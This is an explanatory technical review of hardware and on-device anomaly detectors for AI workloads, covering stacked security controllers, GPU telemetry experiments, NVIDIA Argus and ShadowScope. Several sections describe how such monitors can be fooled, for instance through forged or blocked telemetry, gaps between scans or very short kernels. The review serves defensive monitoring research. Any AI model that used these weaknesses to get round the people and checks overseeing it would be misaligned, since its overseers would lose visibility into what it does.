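# On-device anomaly detection for AI workloads and how far it can replace a central server

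## What an on-device detector does and why its data might stay local

An anomaly detector is a program or circuit that learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when a reading departs from it. Banks use these detectors to monitor card payments, and factories use them to monitor motors. They can also monitor an AI workload, which is the computation that trains an AI model or runs a trained one to get answers (inference). The workload usually runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or another accelerator, a chip specialised for the matrix multiplications in neural networks. The chip may be in a data centre with thousands of others or in an edge device, such as a car or a medical wearable, which runs the model near the source of the data.

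Most monitoring of AI hardware is central. Each machine sends telemetry (readings of its power, temperature, clock speed and memory traffic) to a server, where software checks it for trouble. An on-device detector does the checking on or beside the chip itself, so the telemetry doesn't have to leave the machine. How much of the server's job it can take over depends on what it can detect, what resources it needs, and how much else has to be trustworthy for its alarms to be reliable.

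### The parts of a detector

Every detector starts with a sensor, which may be a thermometer in the chip or a register that counts events. Raw readings are rarely useful as they come, so the next step condenses them into features. A hardware counter, for instance, often holds a running total, and a running total only ever goes up. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), a design for monitoring small AI devices, therefore takes the difference between successive readings,

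δz(t) = z(t) − z(t − 1),

which gives the number of events in the latest interval. Other features condense much more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current flowing into a GPU for five seconds at a time, roughly 50 million samples, and reduced each recording to 30 numbers. Most of the 30 describe how the signal spreads over high and low frequencies.

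The detector compares the features with its baseline, the stored description of normal behaviour. A baseline can simply be a permitted range for each feature. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) uses eight features and sets their ranges from clean runs, allowing a total false-alarm rate of 1%. Any of the eight features can cause a false alarm, so each is allowed an eighth of that rate, 0.125%, split equally between values that are too high and too low.

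A neural network can also serve as the baseline. Wani and Sarangi (2026), in *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, describe a common kind, the autoencoder, which squeezes a stretch of N readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Practice on normal data makes it good at rebuilding normal data and poor at rebuilding anything else. The rebuilding error can therefore act as the score, a single number for how unusual the readings are:

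score = (1/N) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Here xⱼ is an actual reading and x̂ⱼ the rebuilt one.

The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. *BARE-AI* (2026), a defence for AI accelerators, sets it at the mean of clean measurements plus two standard deviations. If those measurements followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would exceed the threshold, more than twice the share that Sateesan and Dushku allow. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate (the share of normal cases the detector wrongly flags), but it also tends to lower the detection rate (the share of abnormal cases it flags).

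The response to an alarm may be a line in a log, a message to an engineer or an automatic stop. In *3D Guard-Layer*, Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) propose handing control to a spare model.

On-device detection doesn't need much hardware. Benmachiche, Rais and Slimi (2025), in *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection*, surveyed detectors for small devices and put simple threshold methods at under 10 kilobytes of memory and a popular tree-based method at under 160 kilobytes. Wani and Sarangi's autoencoder takes up 425 kilobytes, which fits in the permanent storage of a cheap microcontroller.

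### Signals and threats

Physical sensors measure temperature, power, current and clock speed. On NVIDIA's GPUs, software reads most of these through an interface called NVML. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, used it to collect 20 readings ten times a second. Some signals react much faster than others. When they put the GPU under full load, power jumped at once, but temperature took about two minutes to level off. An engineer can also measure current without relying on the GPU's software by clamping a probe around the power cable.

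Performance counters are hardware registers that count events inside a chip, such as instructions executed or memory reads. They measure computation more directly than a temperature sensor does. *From Sensors to Silicon* notes that a chip can usually count only a few kinds of event at once, so someone has to choose in advance which ones to count.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. The features in Sateesan and Dushku's monitor include the average and largest activation at particular layers, along with the model's confidence in its answer. These activation and confidence features are probably more useful than any electrical measurement for judging whether a model is behaving properly, because a vision model that misreads a stop sign should draw about as much power as one that reads it correctly.

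Such signals might reveal unauthorized computation, where somebody uses the chip for work its owner never approved. Cryptocurrency mining is the usual example, though a regulator may worry about a company that trains a model on hardware it has declared to be doing inference. The signals might also reveal theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Benda and colleagues imitated this theft by repeatedly copying a gigabyte of data out of GPU memory. The GPU drew 33.6 watts, less than the 44.6 it drew when idle, so a rule that flagged only high power would miss it.

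Other attacks change the model on the device. Rowhammer repeatedly accesses rows of a memory chip to flip bits in neighbouring rows, and if those rows hold weights, the model changes without any error message. Other tampering or memory faults can also change weights. An intact model can still receive inputs it cannot handle, either out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data, or adversarial examples, which an attacker has adjusted to produce a wrong answer. Finally, the hardware may be faulty, and the worst outcome is silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error message.

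No single signal covers everything on this list. Benda and colleagues concede that counters and physical sensors may miss threats with a small footprint, such as slow copying of data or a dormant backdoor.

### Where the detector trains, judges and reports

The term "on-device" covers three decisions that a designer can make separately: where to train the baseline, where to compare new readings with it, and who receives the alarm.

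In *BARE-AI*, the detector is trained beforehand on examples of clean and attacked runs, and only detection happens while the accelerator is running. Microsoft's Defender security software, which is in everyday commercial use, has a similar split. It reads the processor's performance counters through an Intel technology and looks for the repeated arithmetic of cryptocurrency mining, so strictly speaking it recognises a known bad pattern rather than a departure from normal. Microsoft leaves it on by default. The counters and the processing are on the user's computer, but in the business version the alert appears in a security centre for administrators.

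NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, keeps much less on the machine. A small program there streams telemetry to a cloud service, which analyses it and can alert the customer by email or Slack. The program can also run a quick health scan locally or write its readings to a file without a network connection, according to its manual, NVIDIA's *Usage*. It should need less than 1% of the processor's time and less than 500 megabytes of memory. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), an outside verifier owns the current probe, keeps the reference recordings and does the judging, because the machine's owner is the party under suspicion.

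Training is probably the hardest of the three to keep on the device. Normal behaviour drifts as hardware ages and software changes, and Benmachiche and colleagues found that existing methods either assume it stays constant or rely on the cloud for retraining. In on-device training, the device fits or updates its baseline of normal behaviour itself. This avoids depending on the cloud, but an attacker who is present during training could poison the baseline.

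Even when detection happens on the device, it matters which circuits perform it. The cheapest option is software on the same processor as the workload, but Sateesan and Dushku object that a busy system may delay such software and an attacker who has taken over the system may disable it. Separate circuitry in the same chip or package avoids both problems. Kurshan and colleagues propose stacking a second layer of silicon above or below the AI chip and wiring it directly to the sensors. The direct wiring matters because if the readings pass through the main operating system, whoever controls that system also controls what the separate circuit receives. A detector on another machine is the hardest for an intruder to reach, but it too can judge only the readings it receives.

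### Testing the case for local processing

Reliance on the cloud slows an AI system's response to an attack, as Kurshan and colleagues argue, but the delay matters less when other steps take longer. Gargiulo and Kulp need a five-second recording before they can classify anything, so a network round trip of 100 milliseconds would add 2% to the wait. If the alarm then goes to somebody's inbox, the network delay is negligible. Local detection is useful when the decision and the response are both automatic and quick, for instance when a model steers a robot arm and the monitor has to block a bad output before the arm moves.

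Network failure is a stronger argument for local detection. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* reports that when Google Cloud went down on 12 June 2025, the monitoring its customers relied on failed too, so they couldn't see how the outage was affecting their business. Google could not post a first report on its own public status page for about an hour. Smaller failures of this kind are routine. Datadog's *Delayed Monitors Notifications* (2026) records an incident in May in which trouble at an upstream provider delayed the company's alerts. A local detector keeps working during such failures, but unless it also responds locally, its alarm has to travel over the same broken network. A machine that has lost power can't raise an alarm, though a central server can treat its silence as a warning.

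Privacy is also a concern, because telemetry can identify machines and reveal what they are doing. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists hostnames, public and private IP addresses, and GPU and disk serial numbers alongside power and clock readings. Removing the identifiers would only partly help. Gargiulo and Kulp could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from electrical current alone, so a rival with a power trace can tell when a company is training a model. A company that runs its own central monitoring server, however, doesn't share its data with anyone new.

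Bandwidth is the only argument for keeping data local that simple arithmetic can settle. Twenty 8-byte readings, taken ten times a second, produce 1,600 bytes a second, or about 138 MB a day. The table compares this with the output of current probes at 2 bytes a sample.

| Data from one GPU | Bytes per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 NVML readings at 10 Hz, as in Benda and colleagues | 1,600 | 138 MB |
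| Current at 199,808 samples a second, as in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | 399,616 | 34.5 GB |
| Current at 10 MHz, as in Gargiulo and Kulp | 20,000,000 | 1.7 TB |
| 30 features of 8 bytes from each 5 seconds of that current | 48 | 4.1 MB |

A data centre could easily carry the NVML stream, since ten thousand GPUs would produce only 128 megabits a second. Sending the raw 10 MHz trace from the same GPUs would be much harder, because it would take 1.6 terabits a second. Even the NVML stream, at 4 gigabytes a month per device, could be too much for a battery-powered device on a mobile data plan.

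The last row weakens the argument, though, because once a small computer next to the probe has computed the 30 features, there is less to send than in the NVML case. Slower sampling also lowers accuracy only slightly. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. Bandwidth is therefore a good reason to compute features near the sensor, but it has very little bearing on where to judge them.

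### Altered data

Keeping data on the device also prevents it from being altered in transit, but the measurement itself or the stored baseline may still be false.

Local processing removes the risk in transit, but ordinary cryptography also removes most of it. A digital signature lets a server check that a message came from a particular machine and arrived unaltered, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading it. This protection depends on the set-up. NVIDIA accepts only an encrypted web connection between its program and the Fleet Intelligence service, but an operator who instead opens the program to other monitoring tools over a network gets unencrypted HTTP. Signatures and encryption don't stop an attacker from blocking messages, but the same attacker could also block the alarm from a local detector. In both cases, the remedy is to have the machine regularly send signed messages that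 all is well and to treat their absence as an alarm.

A signature doesn't show whether the reading was true when the machine signed it. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator controls the software that reads a GPU's telemetry, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about its own state, addresses part of this problem.

Measurements can also mislead without an attacker, as an outage in London showed in October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) describes a data centre with two local controllers, one active and one on standby, that were meant to start the generators if the mains failed. Staff had disconnected one of the two mains feeds for repairs. When a cable fault cut the other, the controllers' shared sensors still detected voltage on the disconnected feed because they were on the utility's side of the open breaker. Both controllers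 registered this as a healthy supply and left the generators off. The batteries ran down within minutes, and the disruption to customers lasted just over six hours. The decision was entirely local, and the standby controller could not prevent the error because it relied on the same sensors.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* includes a test in which the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording a baseline for the declared work, so training becomes part of what counts as normal. Keeping the baseline on the device doesn't prevent this and may make later tampering easier, since edge devices in the field are, as Benda and colleagues put it, "nearly impossible to fully physically secure".

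### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector that judges ten readings a second makes 864,000 judgements a day. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises 8,640 false alarms in a day of normal operation, or one every ten seconds. If a real attack lasts for one minute that day and the detection rate is 90%, the attack produces 540 true alarms among roughly 9,200, so about 94% of the alarms are false. This holds wherever the detector runs, but the consequences differ. An engineer at a central console will soon start to ignore the alarms, while a local detector with an automatic stop would halt the workload every ten seconds.

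One way to reduce false alarms is to judge less often. Judging once every five seconds lowers them to 173 a day. Another way is to wait for several flags in a row. If errors were independent, three in a row would occur by chance once in a million tries, which is less than once a day. But they are not independent, because a GPU's temperature barely changes in a tenth of a second, so a reading that crosses the threshold by accident tends to be followed by others that do too. Waiting also works only when the cause persists. A corrupted weight affects every later inference until someone restores it, but Sateesan and Dushku observe that the monitor has only one chance to catch a lone adversarial input.

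It also takes a long test to show that a detector raises few enough false alarms. Five minutes of clean recording at 10 Hz contains 3,000 readings. Even if the detector flags none of them, and even assuming the readings are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still produce 864 false alarms a day.

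## A security controller stacked on the AI chip

Kurshan and colleagues propose a security controller for edge devices called the 3D Guard-Layer, built as a stacked layer of silicon. Their November 2025 paper describes the design and estimates its cost. A year later, Benda and colleagues, including two of the three designers, published measurements of how different attacks affect a GPU's sensor readings.

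### How the stack works

A chip has a front, which carries the transistors and wiring, and a back of plain silicon. Manufacturers can bond two chips front to front, connecting their wiring through microscopic solder bumps. They can also bond the front of one chip to the back of the other, but the connections must then pass through the silicon in metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias. For packages that already contain several chips, Kurshan and colleagues would build the controller into the interposer, a slab of silicon that lies beneath the chips and carries the wiring between them. One controller could then monitor every chip above it.

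The short vertical connections link the controller directly to the sensors. Most AI chips already contain temperature sensors and activity monitors, and designers could add others for power and electrical noise. Because the controller lies over or under the circuits, it can read each block of the chip separately. The temperature Benda and colleagues read through NVML is a single figure for the whole GPU die, so it can't show whether the memory interface or the arithmetic units are heating up.

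Kurshan and colleagues want to use this detail to work out what the model is doing. If one area of a chip processes images and another processes sound, an attack hidden in a picture may cause a burst of activity in the image area, and any activity in an area the input shouldn't use is suspicious. They expect to learn more this way from neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. The method would probably reveal much less on a GPU, where the same arithmetic units process an image at one moment and text the next.

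The controller also runs backup models, which the paper calls shadow models. A shadow model can process the same scene as the main model at the same time, but through different sensors, such as a second camera. A large disagreement between their outputs is a warning. If both models used the same camera, misleading input from it would probably lead both to the same wrong answer, much as happened with the two generator controllers in London.

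If the controller detects that an attacker has compromised the main model, it fails over to a shadow model. If the attack came through a sensor, the controller can also switch sensors, and during a network attack the device can keep running offline. The paper assigns these jobs to five software agents but gives only outline code for them.

It also leaves open how capable the spare model has to be. A full copy of the main model would need about as much hardware as the original and would share its weaknesses. A smaller model would need less but would presumably be less accurate, so an attacker who could set off false alarms could force the device onto its weaker model. The device would also still depend partly on the cloud, because the shadow models coordinate with cloud systems to keep track of new attacks.

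### What the extra layer costs

The connections take up little of the AI chip. Kurshan and colleagues count no via overhead in three of their four arrangements. The exception is a controller bonded to the back of the AI chip, where the vias have to pass through the AI chip itself. They assume vias 3 micrometres wide at a spacing of 10 micrometres, and estimate that 100,000 of them would use 0.47% of the smallest system they compare, which measures 150 square millimetres. This figure matches the area of the holes alone:

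100,000 × π × (1.5 µm)² ≈ 0.71 mm², and 0.71 / 150 ≈ 0.47%

With one via in every 10-by-10-micrometre square, the array would spread over 10 square millimetres, or 6.7% of the chip. Circuits can use some of the space between the vias, so the real loss should be between the two figures. A design with 10,000 vias, which is still a lot of connections for reading sensors, would lose at most 0.67% of the chip.

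Kurshan and colleagues estimate that the second chip raises manufacturing cost by 3.75% for high-end and mid-range systems and by close to 60% for the cheapest. They don't show the calculation, but a roughly fixed price for the extra layer would produce a spread like this, because the systems they compare differ twentyfold in cost. For example, a $37.50 layer would add 3.75% to the cost of a $1,000 system and 60% to that of a $62.50 system. A maker of cheap cameras or wearables would therefore find the layer hard to justify. The cost analysis leaves out power and heat, which are the tightest limits on a sealed, battery-powered device.

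### The L40S experiment

Benda and colleagues set out to show that attacks are visible in a GPU's sensor readings. They used NVIDIA's L40S, a card with 48 GB of memory and a 350-watt power limit, on a computing cluster at North Carolina State University. They took 20 readings at 10 Hz, including temperature, power, clock speeds, memory errors and traffic on PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Most recordings lasted five minutes.

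Three of the six workloads represented normal use:

- **Idle:** the researchers reserved the GPU and ran nothing on it.
- **Training:** the GPU multiplied matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers without a pause.
- **Inference:** a small two-layer network processed batches of input, with gaps of 40 milliseconds between them.

The other three represented attacks:

- **Proxy miner:** a program stood in for cryptocurrency mining.
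- **Data copying:** this was the imitation of weight theft, with its repeated 1 GB transfers out of GPU memory. The paper labels this run "DDoS", a term that normally means flooding a service with traffic.
- **Rowhammer:** a program hammered a 192 MB buffer, four times the size of the GPU's cache, so the accesses had to reach the memory chips.

The table gives the main readings. Utilization is the activity NVML reports for the GPU's computing units, and PCIe traffic is the data the GPU sends out. A dash means the paper gives no number.

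| Workload | Power (W) | Clock (MHz) | Utilization | PCIe traffic (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 44.6 | varies, 0 to 1,755 | 0% | – |
| Training | 348.9 | 1,478 | 99.7% | – |
| Inference | under 90 | 2,520 | 0% | 627 |
| Proxy miner | 87.2 | 2,422 | 0% | 41 |
| Data copying | 33.6 | 210 | 0% | 603 |
| Rowhammer | 237 | 2,520 | 100% | 752 |

No single column separates all six workloads, but combinations do. Utilization separates training and Rowhammer from the other four. Power then separates those two, because the Rowhammer program spends much of its time waiting for memory and draws 112 watts less. Among the other four, the miner is identifiable by its low PCIe traffic. Data copying and inference send almost the same amount of traffic, but the clock runs at 210 MHz during copying and 2,520 MHz during inference. Copying differs from idling in its combination of lower power and noticeable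 traffic, and Benda and colleagues stress that neither signal would be enough on its own.

### Doubts about the signatures

The gap between training and Rowhammer is the most convincing result, because it is large and doesn't depend on any unusual reading. But it may not identify Rowhammer, because a language model generating text one word at a time is also usually limited by memory and could well show the same full utilization at moderate power. The three normal workloads didn't include one. The GPU's memory-error counters stayed at zero in every run, so the experiment recorded hammering but no sign that it had flipped a bit.

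The miner's signature is weaker. Benda and colleagues describe high clock speeds and raised power at zero utilization as "uncharacteristic of any legitimate workload class", yet their inference run also registered zero utilization, at a slightly higher clock speed. The main remaining difference is PCIe traffic, which an attacker could easily increase because sending another 600 KB a second would use a tiny fraction of the link's capacity. A legitimate inference service that returned only short answers might also send as little as the miner.

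It is also unclear what the miner was doing. According to the paper, it ran the same matrix multiplication as the training workload but drew a quarter of the power. Benda and colleagues attribute this to differences in scheduling, and say that mining code can evade the utilization counter. The readings would also fit a program that kept the GPU at high clock speeds without giving it much to compute. Real miners usually work a GPU hard, because they earn nothing while it is idle.

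The data-copying run has a more serious inconsistency. NVIDIA rates the card's PCIe link at 64 GB a second, or about 32 GB a second each way. At that speed a 1 GB copy takes about 31 milliseconds, and even an inefficient program that makes such copies continuously should move gigabytes every second. The reported mean is 603 KB a second, roughly 1/50,000 of the link's one-way limit. At that rate one copy would take about 28 minutes, and a five-minute run would complete less than a fifth of it.

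The paper doesn't explain this. The program may have stalled, which would fit the low power, the low clock and a temperature of 25 °C, almost five degrees below idle. Or the counter may have missed most of the transfers. Until someone repeats the measurement, the claimed signature of weight theft is unreliable. The miner's signature is unreliable too, because it depends on the same counter.

### From separate clusters to a working detector

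The paper concludes that the separation between workloads "enables accurate anomaly classification", but it reports no classifier, and so no detection rate or false-positive rate. Measuring these would require setting thresholds on some runs and testing them on others, preferably with different programs and cards. Thousands of readings from one run are a poor substitute for separate runs, because they all come from the same program under the same conditions. A later section describes larger tests of NVML readings by other researchers.

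Averages over a whole run also make detection look easier than it is. When training starts, the card is cold and the clock runs near 2,520 MHz, so for about the first 30 seconds the readings overlap with those for inference. A detector that produces a result ten times a second would have to handle that overlap. Temperature also depends on what the card was doing beforehand. The training run began at 32 °C and the Rowhammer run at 39 °C, so part of the difference between their temperature curves may not come from the workloads.

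Sharing a GPU makes detection even harder. In earlier runs, the cluster let other people's jobs onto the same card, and a GPU that should have been idle showed 99% utilization. Benda and colleagues solved this by reserving the whole card for each run, which is reasonable in an experiment but impossible for an operator who rents one GPU to several customers. Attacks would also normally happen while the GPU is doing legitimate work. If it is busy answering requests, copying the weights won't bring its power below the idle level, so the low-power signature would disappear.

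Nobody has yet built the stacked chip, so the experiment tests only the signals it might use. Benda and colleagues argue that hardware monitoring can withstand a compromised operating system, but they collected their readings through NVML from an ordinary user account on the monitored machine. An intruder in control of that machine could have falsified or blocked the readings. A stacked controller would avoid this by reading the sensors directly, but it wouldn't automatically receive the same 20 readings. Its designers would have to find equivalents for figures such as utilization, which reach NVML through NVIDIA's driver. They would also have to show that the differences remain visible on a device that draws only a few watts, since the 112-watt gap in the experiment couldn't occur there.

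Benda and colleagues concede that these sensors may miss quiet attacks. They rely on other parts of the Guard-Layer design to catch those, including monitoring activity by area, but their study does not test those parts.

### A supervisor on the same chip

Existing hardware can make it much harder for an intruder to switch off the monitor and somewhat harder to alter its readings.

*From Sensors to Silicon* (November 2026) uses a chip with two kinds of processor. Four application cores run Linux and the AI software, while two smaller real-time cores, built for tasks with strict deadlines, act as supervisors. The paper evaluates the design on AMD's ZCU104, a commercial development board. The real-time cores line up the incoming readings by time and mark any that are missing or out of date. A diagnostic model then estimates what is wrong from five possible causes, which can occur together: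 a failing sensor, unfamiliar input, a cyber anomaly, a hardware fault, and an overloaded or overheated chip. The model can only propose a remedy, which the real-time cores carry out before checking that it worked.

In tests with three vision models, the diagnosis matched the exact combination of causes in about 91.8% of cases. It was correct 99.7% of the time when nothing was wrong, and it recognised 95.5% of the cyber anomalies. The paper calls its accuracy figures for pairs of causes provisional. Monitoring raised the time per inference from 12.8 to 13.2 milliseconds and the energy by about 4%. The added circuits took up about 1.4% of the chip's programmable logic, far less hardware than a second chip would need. Diagnosing a problem and choosing a remedy took about 55 milliseconds. Including the final check, switching to another sensor took a median of 213 milliseconds, and resetting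 the accelerator took a median of 765 milliseconds.

However, the two sides of the chip are not fully separate. Linux collects the processor's performance counters and the AI model's confidence scores and puts them in shared memory for the real-time cores, so malware that controls Linux could falsify both. The paper rules out recovery from an attacker who can also compromise the supervisor and fabricate telemetry at will. Its cyber tests were limited to traffic bursts, network delays and disturbances to running software, and did not include a real break-in.

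Another test gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the supervisor would lose by ignoring readings from Linux, which supplies two of the six groups. When two groups were unavailable, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.7%. False readings would probably do more harm than missing ones, because the supervisor can detect a gap but has no simple way to detect a false reading that looks plausible.

### A monitor on the network card

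NVIDIA's DOCA Argus separates the monitor further from the workload by running it on BlueField, a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. According to the *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, the card reads selected parts of the host computer's memory directly, so the host needs no monitoring software. Argus identifies the host's version of Linux and uses a matching map to find the operating system's internal records. From these it works out which programs are running, which files they have open and which network connections they have made. It also reports operating data for each GPU, by default once a second.

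Argus then applies a set of rules to this activity. Its baseline is easiest to define for containers, software packages that start from a fixed image, because every copy of an image should behave alike. If a container runs a program that wasn't in its original image, or one that somebody has modified, Argus raises a high-severity alert.

NVIDIA says that Argus uses none of the host's processor time, and the older 3.2.0 edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* calls the design "zero-overhead", but neither claim comes with measurements. Reading the host's memory must use some memory and PCIe bandwidth, though perhaps too little to notice. The host also needs a BlueField-3 card or newer, and an operating-system setting called IOMMU passthrough. The IOMMU can restrict which parts of memory attached devices may reach, and passthrough generally lifts that restriction for the host's own devices.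 An operator who didn't already use passthrough would therefore give up some protection against malicious devices to run the monitor.

Argus keeps its event log locally and exports nothing until the operator turns export on. But NVIDIA promotes it as a data source for central security platforms, and its guide includes sample settings for Splunk and Elasticsearch. NVIDIA also describes streaming the telemetry to GPU systems for AI analysis. The card would therefore handle detection, with investigation done elsewhere.

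Exporting the data creates a privacy risk. Argus can report the commands people type and the arguments programs start with, and these sometimes include passwords or customers' names. NVIDIA nevertheless says that the exported telemetry contains no personally identifiable information.

The card protects Argus quite well, but the records that Argus reads are in the host's memory, where an intruder who controls the operating system can rewrite them. NVIDIA has an alert for hidden processes, which are one form of this tampering, but no list of alerts can cover every possible forgery. Argus also scans at intervals that the operator sets, so a program that starts and finishes between scans might escape notice.

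Even with perfect records, Argus would miss changes to the model itself, because it monitors the software around the model. If Rowhammer flipped a bit in a weight stored on the GPU, the same approved program would keep running with the same files and network connections, so Argus would not raise an alert.

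## ShadowScope and the checking of GPU programs against known good runs

Argus checks which programs are running, but performance counters can show what a program does on the GPU. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) records counter readings while a program runs in trusted conditions and compares later runs with the recording. Chip designers verify new circuits in a similar way, against a reference they call a golden model. Other researchers have used power consumption or electromagnetic emissions to check programs this way on small processors, but those programs behaved almost identically on every run. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once and may schedule them differently each time, so two correct runs of the same program can produce noticeably different readings.

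### Dividing a program into segments

The CPU gives a GPU its work in kernels, functions that run across many threads. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, each layer shows up as one kernel. ShadowScope compares each kernel separately with a recording of a known good run. Because the comparison restarts at each kernel, a delay near the start of the program doesn't put every later reading out of step with the recording and make a normal run look wrong.

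Almusaddar and colleagues find the boundaries by inserting a tiny extra kernel before and after each real one. In their sample code, this marker kernel has 160 threads that each perform a compare-and-swap, which changes a number in memory only if it still has an expected value. Ordinary GPU programs seldom use this operation, so a burst of it in the counters marks a boundary. The markers could also encode the size of the input, which would let the monitor pick the right recording from several. However, somebody has to add the markers to the application.

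A thread on the CPU reads the counters repeatedly through CUPTI, NVIDIA's programming interface for them. The Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, groups its computing units into 80 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own counters. The monitor tracks four counters on each SM, for instructions, memory reads, memory writes and compare-and-swaps, so each reading contains 320 numbers.

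The V100 can count 82 kinds of event, but software can read counters together only if they have the same number of copies. The instruction counter has 80 copies, while one of the memory counters has 16, each covering five SMs. A monitor therefore can't read both at once, and Almusaddar and colleagues had to use different counters for different attacks.

### The decision rule

The series of readings from one segment is called a trace. ShadowScope measures how closely a new trace y follows the reference trace x by cross-correlation. In the standard formula, the correlation when one trace is shifted by k readings is

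r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xₜ − x̄)² · Σ (yₜ₊ₖ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two traces. The monitor looks for the shift that gives the best fit, which compensates for small delays. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match. The monitor tolerates three mismatches in a row, but a fourth raises an alarm, and the design then stops the program.

This formula compares the shapes of two traces and ignores their scale, so the correlation would still be 1 if malicious code doubled every count. Steady workloads are also hard to judge, because subtracting the average leaves little but noise.

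The paper doesn't make clear how much of a program one mismatch covers. If it covers a whole layer, as the AlexNet example suggests, the monitor would miss an attack on a single layer unless the attack also disturbed the next three. Skipping a layer can disturb them, because every later layer moves up one place and is compared with the wrong reference, but altering only one layer might not. If a mismatch covers only part of a kernel, a very short kernel may end before the monitor has made four comparisons.

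### Results on two real GPUs

Almusaddar and colleagues tested four attacks, two on the V100 and two on a GeForce RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card. For each program, they collected 100 reference traces, another 100 normal traces and 100 traces under attack.

In a buffer overflow, an input too large for its allotted space overwrites neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of a function, the attacker can make the GPU run different code. The attack on model layers uses the same kind of flaw to replace a layer's kernel with one that does nothing, which can make the model's output no better than guessing. In the Rowhammer attack, a hostile program repeatedly accessed the card's memory while the victim program ran. The slowdown attack triggers the refreshes that protect memory against Rowhammer, which blocks parts of the memory and delays other programs. Earlier researchers had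 slowed programs by a factor of up to 4.8 this way.

| Attack | GPU | Programs | Average detection rate (lowest) | Average false-positive rate (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | V100 | 7 general programs | 96% (87%) | 9% (25%) |
| Skipped layer | V100 | 4 image classifiers | 95% (89%) | 2% (4%) |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 7 general programs | 100% (99%) | 4% (12%) |
| Slowdown | RTX 4060 | 7 general programs | 100% (100%) | 4% (12%) |

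The false positive rate for buffer overflows averaged 9% across the seven programs, but four of them had no false positives, so the other three must have averaged about 21%.

The skipped-layer test is the most relevant to AI. In the traces, a normal run of CifarNet, a small image classifier, shows eight kernels between the markers, and the attacked run is missing the second. Detection was perfect for AlexNet and SqueezeNet but fell to 92% for CifarNet and 89% for ResNet-50, which has the most layers of the four. None of the tests included a language model.

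The false-positive rates are high for a monitor that stops programs. If each trace represents one inference, a 2% rate would interrupt a service handling 50 requests per second about once a second. Even the programs with no false positives could have a true rate of up to about 3%, because each had only 100 normal traces.

The Rowhammer result shows that ShadowScope can detect the hammering, but the paper reports no flipped bits. Changing a weight normally doesn't affect a model's instructions or memory accesses, so the counters would probably look normal again once the hammering stopped.

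### Short kernels and shared GPUs

The highest false-positive rate was 25%, for a sorting program whose kernels finish so quickly that CUPTI collected fewer than 20 readings from each. On the RTX 4060, the highest rate was 12%, for a data-compression program. Almusaddar and colleagues found that accuracy fell when a kernel yielded fewer than 50 readings.

A correlation calculated from so few points is unreliable. Suppose a clean run's true correlation with its reference is 0.85. By the usual approximation for independent readings, an estimate from 20 readings would fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time, compared with little more than 1% of the time for 200 readings. Waiting for four mismatches would remove most of these errors if they were independent, but in a short program every comparison has too few readings.

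Modern AI kernels can finish in less than a millisecond. In *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a kernel for attention, a central step in a language model, that took 359 microseconds on NVIDIA's H20 for a batch of 16 sequences. To collect 50 readings in that time, a monitor would need to sample every 7 microseconds, or about 140,000 times a second. NVIDIA has since added an interface that samples at fixed intervals, which users can set in nanoseconds or clock cycles, according to NVIDIA's *CUPTI PM Sampling API*. This might solve the problem, but nobody has tested ShadowScope with it.

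Other programs on the same GPU also disturb the traces. Almusaddar and colleagues compared 20 traces of AlexNet running alone with 20 for each kind of interference. They scored similarity by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of a trace to find the best alignment. The average score was 0.982 when AlexNet ran alone, 0.953 when it ran beside more copies of itself, and 0.897 when it ran beside a simple program that adds lists of numbers. The decision rule's 0.8 threshold applies to correlation, a different measure, so these scores don't show whether such traces would pass it. The researchers concede that false positives may rise but don't measure by how much.

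Interference is a particular problem for the Rowhammer and slowdown tests, which relied on memory counters. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Nsight Compute, its GPU performance analysis tool, warn that these readings can include traffic from other programs and that the tool can't filter it out. This probably helps ShadowScope detect a hostile program on the same GPU, but a harmless program with heavy memory traffic could produce similar readings. The normal traces came from benchmarks run without such a program alongside them, so the 4% false-positive rate may understate the rate on a shared GPU.

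### Moving the check into the hardware

Almusaddar and colleagues designed ShadowScope+ to get around the limits of CUPTI, which samples slowly and restricts which counters software can combine. CUPTI also slows the program and may distort short kernels, though the paper doesn't say by how much. Giving software access to the counters also creates a security risk.

In ShadowScope+, each SM has eight counters, each with a selector that picks one of eight signals, such as a cache miss. The counter goes up by one every clock cycle that the signal is on. At the end of a fixed window, the SM stores the counts with a timestamp and resets the counters. It then sends the counts across the GPU's internal network to a new circuit called the validator.

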